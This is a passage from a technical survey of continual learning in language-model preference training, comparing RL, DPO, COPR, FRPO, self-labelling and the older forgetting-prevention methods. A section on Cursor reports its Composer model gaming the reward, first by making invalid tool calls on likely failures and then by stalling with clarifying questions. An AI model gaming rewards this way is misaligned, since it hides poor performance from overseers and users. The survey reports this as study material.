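Much of CPPO's gain over PPO also has little to do with continual learning. CPPO with learned weights beat PPO by 0.55 on the first task, when there were no earlier preference updates to forget, and by 0.40 on the second. CPPO seems to be partly a more stable form of PPO. The improvement on relationship posts during the second task probably happened because the tasks are similar, and practice at summarising travel posts should help with relationship posts. The judge was trained on the same dataset as the reward models, although people who rated summaries of 100 posts also preferred CPPO's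 to PPO's.

### Whether a model's own outputs protect it

Reinforcement learning may also reduce forgetting without any special penalty, because it trains on responses from the current model (on-policy data), whereas supervised fine-tuning and DPO usually train on a fixed set of responses.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and bases each one's advantage on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and they used no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance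 on the new task and on unrelated benchmarks. As scores on the new task rose, scores on the unrelated benchmarks stayed almost level with GRPO but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was maths.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain that many different policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one near the starting point. Suppose a model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last two are correct. Removing the wrong response and rescaling gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4. This is the closest policy that is always correct, with a KL divergence of 0.69 from the original. If a human demonstrator always writes the third response, supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards 0, 0 and 1, which has a divergence of 1.61. They prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 reward converges to the closest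 policy that is always correct.

They then tested whether distance from the original model explains forgetting. In a small experiment with images of digits and clothes, the KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Changes in the weights were much weaker predictors, with an $R^2$ of 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the $R^2$ for KL divergence was 0.71. In the small experiment, they also calculated the labels that would solve the new task with the least divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is strong evidence that the distribution being learned matters more than the algorithm.

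A comparison on the chemistry task included two on-policy methods and two that train on fixed data. The on-policy methods were GRPO and a simpler method that samples from the model and trains only on its correct answers. The fixed-data methods were supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares good and bad responses without a reference policy. Both on-policy methods caused little forgetting, whereas SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning, so the protection against forgetting didn't come from learning from bad examples. Sequential DPO on stored pairs may share SimPO's weakness, although its reference policy could help and the comparison covered only one task.

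### How on-policy the data has to be

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, first released in October 2025. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or combining numbers to reach a target. They then measured the average loss in performance on a maths benchmark, two safety datasets and the other two tasks. The supervised examples came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives changes in percentage points for the larger models, and a negative loss is an improvement.

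| Model and task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

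GRPO lost far less than supervised fine-tuning in every row, and in four of the six it learned about as much or more. It also lost less on ordinary chat. The Llama model started at 41.6% on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's. It stayed between 41% and 43% after GRPO but fell to between 0% and 23.5% after supervised fine-tuning.

Removing GRPO's KL penalty had little effect on forgetting, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. On-policy data is therefore the most likely reason that both algorithms forget little.

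The training responses don't have to come from the very latest version of the model. Supervised training on responses that the original model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. But when the experimenters generated new responses at the start of each pass over the data and kept the correct ones, forgetting was mild or absent. A developer who lacks the resources for full reinforcement learning could apply this to preference data by having the latest model write new responses before each pass, for people or a reward model to rank.

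Chen, Razin and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of only 0.52 over 18 runs of the two smallest models. Its square, 0.27, is lower than the $R^2$ of 0.71 in *RL's Razor*, although that figure comes from a curved fit to different runs. The correlation is weak partly because the divergences range so widely, from 0.4 to 1,255, but using their logarithms raises it only to about 0.62. For one Llama model, a divergence of 39 went with a loss of 34.6 points on one task, while a divergence of 1,255 went with a loss of 24.2 on another. KL divergence on the new task is therefore a useful warning sign but can't replace tests of old behaviour.

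A simple simulation also tested when the protection fails. The model was a mixture of two bell curves, the first for old knowledge and the second for the new task. On-policy training moved the second curve to its target and left the first almost unchanged, but it damaged the first curve when the target was far away.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning still forgets

Results are less reassuring for longer sequences of tasks. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, taught a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model to recognise 200 kinds of image in ten stages, with five examples of each. GRPO did better than supervised fine-tuning throughout, but the model still forgot a significant amount.

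They found that correct responses with the same reward can differ greatly in how far they have drifted from the previous policy. To test whether this matters, they changed the reward for groups in which every response was correct. Rewarding only the responses with below-average drift reduced forgetting, and rewarding only those with above-average drift made it worse. Their method, RaPO, turns this into a gradual bonus:

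$$R_{\mathrm{total}}(y)=R_{\mathrm{task}}(y)+\lambda\,e^{-a\,D(y)}$$

Here $D(y)$ is the average rise in log-probability per token since the last task, with negative values set to zero. Suppose a group consists of two correct responses with $D$ values of 0.1 and 1.0. GRPO gives both an advantage of zero because their rewards are equal. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $a=1$, their rewards become 1.45 and 1.18, so training favours the response closer to the old policy.

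In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier studies had used tasks the models could already partly do. They chose five datasets released between May and October 2025, covering medicine, navigation, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts, and trained Qwen3-VL-4B on them in sequence. The last column of the table below shows backward transfer, calculated with the formula given earlier.

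| Method | Average just after learning | Final average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | −28.1 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | −13.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | −8.2 |
| GSPO, a later variant of GRPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | −17.7 |
| CPO, their own method | 69.7 | 67.3 | −3.0 |

The model forgot about half as much with GRPO as with supervised fine-tuning, which fits the earlier studies, but a loss of 13.6 points per task is not negligible. Its general abilities also declined, with its average score on 11 other benchmarks falling from 59.5 to 53.1 after GRPO and to 44.9 after supervised fine-tuning. The two sets of findings are compatible if unfamiliar tasks require larger changes, as the bell-curve simulation suggests, and if losses build up over several updates.

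Luo and colleagues blame the KL penalty for covering only new prompts, the gap described at the start. They prove that the fall in old-task reward is at most

$$B\,\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{old}}}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum response length and $D_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. For 200-token responses and rewards from 0 to 1, a divergence of 0.0001 limits the fall to 0.1. Above 0.01, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. They say that the ordinary penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention, although for the 4-billion-parameter model in the table it reduced forgetting considerably at little cost to learning.

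After each task, CPO marks the parameters that changed the most and penalises further changes to them, so it doesn't need to store old data. When the same number of parameters was marked at random, the final average was 56.2, barely above GSPO's 55.9, so the choice of parameters matters. More than half of CPO's lead over GSPO comes from the navigation task, where CPO scored 73.7 and GSPO scored 43.2.

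Forgetting can even happen within a single training run on one dataset. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, point out that GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all the responses to it are correct or all are wrong. As the model improves, the prompts it has mastered drop out of training, and its ability on them can fade. To isolate this effect, they saved the successful responses from GRPO runs and used them for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six comparisons. On coding, a Llama model trained in the original order lost 12.4 points from its best earlier results on each prompt, compared with 4.3 when the order was shuffled, and its final score was lower (53.2% versus 57.0%).

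Shuffling isn't possible during live training because it requires future responses, but replaying earlier responses is. When Shen and colleagues mixed earlier successes into the ordered data, forgetting fell in all six comparisons, while final accuracy rose in three and fell in three. They found that replay also reduced forgetting in actual reinforcement learning, and final accuracy was about the same or higher.

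### Why preferences may be harder than checkable answers

In these five studies of on-policy training, the new task almost always had an answer that a program could check. Training on preferences instead uses a reward model, which scores each response on a continuous scale.

The argument in *RL's Razor* depends on having many equally good solutions. In the example with two correct responses, training can keep both. But if a reward model scores the second response 1.0 and the third 1.1, the highest-scoring policy without a KL penalty always gives the third, so the model ends up as far from where it started as it does with supervised fine-tuning, and at the same point. The 0.1 difference may also be an error in the reward model. A KL penalty or early stopping would limit the movement, and both may matter more when training on preferences than the experiments with checkable answers suggest.

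Graded scores may also help by making exact ties within a group rare, so that prompts are less likely to drop out of training as they did in the experiments by Shen and colleagues. Direct evidence is scarce. CPPO's experiment did use human preferences, and ordinary PPO's loss of 0.08 on the first task was about 7% of its gain over the supervised model. But the experiment covered only two similar summarisation tasks, and the penalty on the reward model had already reduced the loss.

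### Preparing a model for later updates

The methods so far act during the update, whereas *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) changes the training that comes before it. Its method, FRPO (fine-tuning robust policy optimisation), aims to train a policy that would keep a high reward even if someone later fine-tuned it for another purpose.

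It treats the future update as an adversary that can move the policy to any $Q$ within a KL distance $\rho$:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{Q:\;\mathbb{E}_x\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(x,y)]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Searching over every possible $Q$ would be impossible, but the inner problem has an exact solution. For a suitable $\lambda$, the reward part becomes

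$$-\lambda\,\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\mathrm{Var}(r)$$

The approximation holds when $\lambda$ is large. This objective penalises a policy that sometimes gives very bad responses. Such a policy is fragile because a small later change can make those responses more common.

Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 0.80, while another earns 1 on 85% of its responses and 0 on the rest. Ordinary training selects the second because its average reward is higher, at 0.85. With $\lambda=0.2$, the second policy's robust value is 0.37, so FRPO selects the first. With $\lambda=2$, the second policy's robust value is 0.81, slightly above the first policy's 0.80, so FRPO selects the second.

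In the main safety experiment, Sabbaghi and colleagues used either FRPO or GRPO to train Mistral and Qwen models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, then fine-tuned the models on general instructions or school maths. The FRPO models kept more of their refusals. The Mistral models scored similarly on maths, 56.2% with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO, so learning less from the maths data does not explain the difference.

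The clearest numbers come from two versions of a maths model, one trained with GRPO and one with FRPO ($\lambda=2$), that were later fine-tuned on code. Both scored 73.0% on a maths benchmark before the code training. Afterwards, the GRPO version scored 42.3% and the FRPO version scored 64.5%, while their coding scores were nearly equal, at 62.5% and 62.4%. The scores after code training are averages over three fine-tuning runs, with an uncertainty of about 2 points.

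In the maths experiment, retention was best with $\lambda$ at 1 and 2 and fell to 53.6% at 0.5. In the safety experiment, the best value was about 0.2. A rule of thumb from the theory sets $\lambda$ to the standard deviation of the rewards divided by $\sqrt{2\rho}$. With the range of distances from the safety experiments, this gives 0.09–0.35 for safety and about 0.65–2.5 for maths, which narrows the search in both cases.

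FRPO needs no old data at update time and takes no more computation than GRPO. But the developer has to use it in advance, so it offers little to someone adapting a model that another company trained. It could also make the model harder to update when preferences reverse, because if nearby policies all score well under the old reward, the model has to move further before it stops following the old preference.

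### Frequent updates at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, updates models from user behaviour several times a day. Its first system of this kind was Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

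$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when it estimates at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The standard policy-gradient calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current model, so Cursor has to release each new version to collect data for the next step. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate, which implies about the same number of accepted suggestions with fewer interruptions.

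Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, a model that writes and edits code as an agent. Cursor announced this work in March 2026, according to a course from Daily Dose of DS. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that in each cycle Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then runs its test suites and releases the new version if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. In A/B tests, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%.

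Composer also found ways to exploit the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

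Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because users who want to get work done will object. That depends on users noticing and on the reward reflecting what they want. Users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update at first, and it was monitoring that exposed Composer's excessive questions. An edit's survival in a codebase is probably a more reliable signal than a thumbs-up, but it does little to rule out undiscovered security flaws.

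Cursor's results are good evidence that frequent on-policy updates can work in a product. They are weaker evidence about whether the model forgets old behaviours, since Cursor has not published scores for those behaviours over a long series of updates. With an update every five hours, a loss of 0.1 points per update would be too small for most tests to detect but would add up to 10 points in three weeks. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one, as well as with the previous one, would reveal the decline.

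## Learning from responses that nobody has labelled

New prompts reach a deployed model much faster than people can rank the answers to them. Standard RLHF can still use these prompts because the reward model scores whatever the policy writes, but DPO and COPR need a ranking first. In the 2023 version of COPR, Zhang and colleagues get this ranking from the policy itself by adding a small component that learns to score responses.

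### A scoring head on the policy

The component, which they call a value head, reads the network's internal representation of a prompt and response and outputs a single score $s_\theta(x,y)$. It can be tiny. If the representation consists of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-7B, a linear head has 4,097 parameters. While the policy learns from human rankings, the head learns from the same rankings, using the pairwise loss of an ordinary reward model:

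$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{COPF}}-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss described earlier, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{COPF}}$, fits the model to the new targets and preserves its fit to the old ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the two objectives did not conflict.

An update without human rankings then takes four steps:

1. Collect two or more responses to each new prompt, from the policy, from other models or from people.
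2. Score them with the head and sort them.
3. Turn the ranks into advantages and calculate the target probabilities.
4. Train on these targets as if people had supplied the ranking.

The third step uses only the order of the scores, which discards useful information. A pair scored 2.01 and 2.00 gets the same advantages as a pair scored 5 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the head's scores imply a 50.2% chance that the first ranking is right and a 99.3% chance that the second is. A developer could skip pairs with a small gap, or use the gap in place of the fixed advantages.

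### Memory, cost and risk

PPO usually keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a network that predicts rewards. COPR needs the policy and its previous version, or only the policy if the developer calculates the targets in advance. If each network has 7 billion parameters stored at 16-bit precision, the weights take 56 GB for PPO and 28 GB for COPR, or 14 GB with precalculated targets. The gap narrows if the reward model is smaller than the policy. The head also avoids a separate training run. It scores each stored response once, whereas PPO generates new responses throughout training.

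The main risk comes from the policy and its scorer sharing almost all their weights. Every update to the policy changes the representation that the scoring head takes as input, so the head's scores can drift even on pairs it used to rank correctly. A network that can't detect a subtle factual error may both make the error and rank the response containing it highly. A separate reward model often starts from the same language model and can have the same fault, but a developer can freeze it, test it and replace it without changing the policy.

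COPR limits the damage from a single bad score because it only chooses among a few fixed responses, and with linear scores its target moves a pair's log-odds by a fixed $1/\beta$. PPO keeps generating new responses and can reinforce any that the reward model overrates.

Because the method protects old tasks, however, later updates will also protect any mistakes the head made when ranking stored examples. Storing only the examples that people ranked would avoid this.

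### The test on Stanford Human Preferences

Zhang and colleagues tested the head on the 18 domains of Stanford Human Preferences, split into three groups. To form the groups, they trained a separate reward model on each domain and tested it on the other 17. They then grouped the domains so that accuracy would fall a lot between groups. A scorer trained only on the first group should therefore be much less accurate on the others.

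They removed the human rankings from one or two groups and let the head rank the responses instead. The SteamSHP judge scored the resulting policies.

| Groups without human rankings | Domains 1–6 | Domains 7–12 | Domains 13–18 | Average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.909 | 0.897 | +0.027 |
| Domains 13–18 | 0.881 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.902 | +0.033 |
| Domains 7–12 and 13–18 | 0.873 | 0.883 | 0.904 | 0.887 | +0.015 |

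Their table labels the last two runs "task-2 unlabel" and "task-1,2 unlabel". They write that the model first learns to score from the first six domains, so the task numbers must start at zero. If they started at one, the last run would have had no rankings for domains 1–12. The published averages also imply a score of about 0.845 on domains 1–6 after the first stage in all three runs, as expected if each learned them from human rankings.

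The policy did slightly better with the head's rankings of the last group than with people's, but most of that lead comes from domains 7–12, where both runs had human rankings. The two runs' scores differ by 0.011 there and by 0.004 on the group that lost its human rankings. In the 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.010 for COPR's average on the same three groups, so neither the gain of 0.005 nor the loss of 0.010 is clearly more than noise.

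The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than real use would be. The responses came from a human preference dataset with the rankings removed, so people had already found a difference between them. Two samples from one policy are often more alike and harder to rank. Bai and colleagues' reward model, for example, was less accurate on responses from later policies. The judge's training data also covered all 18 domains, including the rankings hidden from the head.

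Zhang and colleagues had the hidden rankings but did not report how often the head reproduced them. They also did not score a policy trained only on domains 1–6, so it is unclear how much of the 0.887 comes from the self-ranked data and how much from ordinary generalisation.

### How mistakes build up

A single round of self-labelling can hide a problem that grows over several. Suppose a scorer trained on human rankings agrees with people on 75% of new pairs. It ranks the next batch, and a new scorer trains on those labels alone. If the new scorer reproduces its training labels 75% of the time, with errors at random, it is right when both scorers are right or both are wrong:

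$$0.75\times0.75+0.25\times0.25=0.625$$

The next table adds two remedies to the example. In one, people label a fifth of each batch without error. In the other, the scorer keeps only the half of its labels it is most confident about, which we assume are 15 points more accurate than its average.

| Round of self-labelling | Self-labels only | One label in five from people | Confident half only |
|---|---|---|---|
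| Start | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 65% | 70% |
| 2 | 56.3% | 61% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 53.1% | 59.4% | 66.3% |

After three rounds, the scorer trained only on self-labels is only slightly more accurate than chance. This model is pessimistic because random errors tend to average out. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, three quarters of the labels on similar pairs are still correct, and a scorer trained on thousands of them can become more accurate than the scorer that produced them.

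Errors that follow a pattern don't average out. Suppose the scorer is wrong on exactly the quarter of pairs where the better answer admits uncertainty. The next scorer can learn this pattern perfectly and stay at 75% accuracy, while the policy moves further in the wrong direction each round. With COPR at $\beta=1$, if each update reaches its target, an honest answer that starts out as likely as a falsely confident one falls to a relative probability of 27% after one round, 12% after two and 5% after three.

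Even random errors weaken the reward signal. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped some of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data before training reward models. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses for a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping 32.6% halved it for one with 2 billion. A scorer that is right 75% of the time gets 25% of its labels wrong, which is between those two levels. Accuracy at ranking pairs did not track the shrinking gap, so a developer who monitors only accuracy could miss the damage. When half the labels were swapped, they held no information about which response was better, and the correlation between reward and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

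*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a model that repeatedly rewards its own responses improves steadily. Its error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. The proof relies on each round making the model more stable and internally consistent. But a consistent model can still judge responses differently from people, as the scorer that prefers false confidence does.

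### A few human labels and many unlabelled responses

Semi-supervised preference training combines a small set of human comparisons with a larger pool of unlabelled responses. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) used 611 labelled pairs (1% of the UltraFeedback dataset) and 20,786 unlabelled single responses from UltraChat. Their method, SSPO, scores each response by its average log-probability per token. It estimates the threshold that best separates winning from losing responses in the labelled pairs, then treats unlabelled responses above the threshold as good and those below as bad.

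To limit early mistakes, training starts with all the weight on human labels and gradually shifts it to the self-labelled responses. The weight on human labels can fall to about 3%, which is their share of the data. The table gives length-corrected win rates, as judged by GPT-4. In SPA, the model repeatedly generates responses and labels them itself.

| Model | Labelled pairs | DPO | SPA | SSPO |
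|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 611 | 17.0% | 18.2% | 26.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 6,113 | 18.0% | 19.1% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 611 | 12.1% | 13.4% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6,113 | 13.0% | 14.5% | 20.7% |

Unlabelled data did not make human labels redundant, since extra human labels helped SSPO more than they helped the other two methods. The gradual shift in weight between human and self-made labels mattered less, as Mistral with 611 pairs still reached 26.0% when the two had equal weight throughout. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the three Mistral models trained on 611 pairs were almost tied, at 7.6 to 7.7 out of 10.

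It is also hard to tell how much the self-made labels contributed. Lee and colleagues show an answer about sewing on a button that follows the layout of a detailed UltraChat response, which could be imitation. Imitation is unlikely to explain everything, because the starting models had already been trained on UltraChat. But a run that treated every unlabelled response as good would have tested this directly.

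Their toy experiment raises a similar doubt. A small model had to learn that the shortest word in a list is better than the longest. Half of the labels were swapped, so the labelled pairs gave no net information about which was better. With ten such pairs, SSPO was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% for DPO. With 100, SSPO's score fell to 56.3%. Lee and colleagues interpret the ten-pair result as robustness to noise, but the labels can't explain it, so it must reflect the unlabelled responses, the model's initial tendencies or chance.

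### Why single responses are harder to label than pairs

A reward model trained on pairs learns only differences between responses to the same prompt. It might score two answers to one prompt 101 and 100, and two answers to another 1 and 0. Both rankings can be correct, but a threshold of 50 would classify both answers to the first prompt as good and both answers to the second as bad. COPF's head avoids this problem because it compares responses to the same prompt.

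Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, measured how much this matters for reward models tailored to individual users. They add a penalty that pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{centre}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{s(x,y_w)+s(x,y_l)}{2}\Big)^2\Big]$$

Unlabelled responses can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether the scores are comparable. In four tests on summaries and general questions, self-labelled responses lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without the penalty and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with it. The penalty alone changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. These figures are for users whose preferences were part of the main training.

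*PerSPL* also takes several precautions against drift. It uses only human labels to convert scores to probabilities, discards uncertain responses, and keeps the human comparisons in the loss. In each round, it also restarts a small part of the reward model from random weights. That part sits on top of a large frozen reward model already trained on preference data, so these results don't show how well self-labelling works without a good scorer to begin with.

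Self-labelling helped less when the unlabelled responses came from unfamiliar models. Xu and colleagues tested this with simulated users, whose preferences came from reward-model scores, and swapped 20% of the preference labels. Self-labelling added 3.21 points when all the unlabelled responses came from the same models as the labelled data, 2.14 when half did and 0.66 when none did. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a change of domain, and it suggests that self-labelling helps least when the new material is most unfamiliar.

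### Filtering and checking self-made labels

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses the usual confidence filter for pairs, which keeps a pair only if the model assigns one of the two orders a probability of at least $\tau$. With $\tau=0.9$, the scores must differ by at least $\log 9\approx2.2$. The method also trains the model to give consistent judgments when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. The filter removes low-confidence mistakes but keeps high-confidence ones, so its threshold should be set using human-labelled pairs from the new domain. In *PerSPL*, accuracy was stable across the thresholds tested, which suggests that the exact value may not need much tuning.

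*GRAM-R²* (2025) describes a reward model that labels successive batches of unlabelled data and retrains on the growing set. The paper names the spread of labelling errors as a main challenge. Its method filters the model's written reasons as well as its labels.

Another option is to keep a second scorer that has never trained on self-made labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) has people label some pairs and language models label others, using the human judgments as a guide, over several rounds. A reward model trained only on human-verified data then helps select consistent labels from a much larger pool. If two scorers are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree on 62.5% of pairs and are right on 90% of those. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair and accuracy stays at 75%, so people should also check some of the pairs on which the scorers agree.

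A second scorer can also reveal over-optimisation after training. For version 12 of Meta's social chat model, Nie and colleagues found that the reward model preferred the new version's answers to the old version's on 70.7% of prompts from users but only 43.7% of internal prompts. In the live test, a measure of active users' engagement with the model fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and keeps both rates below 65%.

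## Comparison with standard continual-learning methods

COPR, CPPO and LifeAlign are worth their complexity only if they beat simpler, older methods for neural networks in general. Most of these older methods add a penalty or stored data to an ordinary training run and work with almost any loss function.

### How the older methods work

An L2 penalty adds a cost for every change to a parameter since the last task:

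$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\big(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\mathrm{old}}\big)^2$$

It treats all parameters alike, although changing some of them does far more damage to old behaviour. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives each parameter its own weight:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\big(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\mathrm{old}}\big)^2$$

$F_i$ is the Fisher information, which in practice is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the old data. By the end of training, gradients from different examples tend to cancel out, but their squares don't.

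Suppose a model has two parameters, both equal to 1 after the old task. On the old examples, the gradient is 3 or −3 for parameter A and 0.5 or −0.5 for parameter B, so $F_A=9$ and $F_B=0.25$. The new task has a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$ for each parameter, so on its own it would move both to 3. With $\lambda=1$, the total loss is lowest at

$$\theta_i=\frac{3+F_i}{1+F_i}$$

The L2 penalty has 1 in place of $F_i$. The last column uses the EWC penalty to estimate the damage to the old task.

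| Penalty | A | B | Loss on new task | Estimated rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 18.5 |
| L2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| EWC | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

EWC keeps A nearly fixed and learns mostly by changing B. Its estimate assumes that each parameter affects the old loss independently and that the changes are small. These assumptions are doubtful for a large update to a language model.

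Memory aware synapses (MAS), which CPPO uses for its reward model, has the same form but measures importance by how strongly a parameter affects the size of the network's output:

$$\Omega_i=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial\,\|f_\theta(x)\|^2}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

This needs prompts but no labels. A related method, task-free continual learning (TFCL), updates its importance weights whenever the training loss levels off, so nobody has to mark where one task ends. All three methods store an old value and an importance weight for every parameter, which takes about 28 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision.

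Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in outputs instead. It records the old model's outputs on the new prompts before training, then discourages the model from drifting away from them:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_t}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{t-1}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

It needs no old data but, like CPPO's penalty, it covers only new prompts.

Plain replay mixes stored examples into the new data. DER++ also stores the old network's raw outputs $z$ (its logits) for each example and trains the model to reproduce them:

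$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{new}}+a\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\|h_\theta(x)-z\|^2+b\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\mathcal{L}(x,y)$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the current network's logits, $R$ is the store, and $a$ and $b$ set the strength of each term. Storing logits takes a lot of space for a language model. With Llama-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the logits for a 100-token response take 6.4 MB at 16-bit precision, so 1,760 such responses would take about 11 GB. COPR instead stores one target number per pair.

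Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) uses stored examples to check each update. It calculates the gradient $g_{\mathrm{old}}$ on a batch of them, and if the new gradient $g$ would raise their loss, it removes the part responsible:

$$\tilde g=g-\frac{g^\top g_{\mathrm{old}}}{g_{\mathrm{old}}^\top g_{\mathrm{old}}}\,g_{\mathrm{old}}\qquad\text{if } g^\top g_{\mathrm{old}}<0$$

If the old gradient is $g_{\mathrm{old}}=(0,1)$ and the new gradient is $g=(1,-2)$, A-GEM updates the model using $(1,0)$. If the new gradient were $(1,2)$, A-GEM would leave it unchanged, because using it would also lower the old loss. If old and new gradients are usually almost at right angles, as Bhandari and colleagues measured for preference data, the correction will be small.

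### Three tasks with Llama-7B

Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper on COPR gives the fullest comparison. They trained Llama-7B with each method on the three tasks described earlier, in the same order. They added EWC, DER++ and the L2 penalty to supervised fine-tuning, and replayed 5% of the old examples when training with DPO and several other preference methods.

RRHF raises the winning response's probability only until it exceeds the losing response's. Chain of hindsight (CoH) trains the model on good and bad responses, each preceded by a verbal label of its quality, then prompts it with the label for a good response when it is in use. SPIN has the model generate the losing responses itself and trains on them with DPO.

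The averages for iterated RLHF and unprotected training are calculated from their task scores, and the last column uses the formula given earlier.

| Method | Questions | Summaries | Reviews | Final average | Backward transfer | Average just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | 0.786 | | |
| COPR | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.680 | 0.778 | −0.019 | 0.791 |
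| DPO with replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.758 | −0.024 | 0.774 |
| SPIN with replay | 0.851 | 0.772 | 0.642 | 0.755 | −0.033 | 0.777 |
| Supervised, DER++ | 0.817 | 0.774 | 0.637 | 0.743 | −0.018 | 0.755 |
| CPPO | 0.821 | 0.756 | 0.649 | 0.742 | −0.031 | 0.763 |
| Supervised, EWC | 0.792 | 0.771 | 0.645 | 0.736 | −0.013 | 0.745 |
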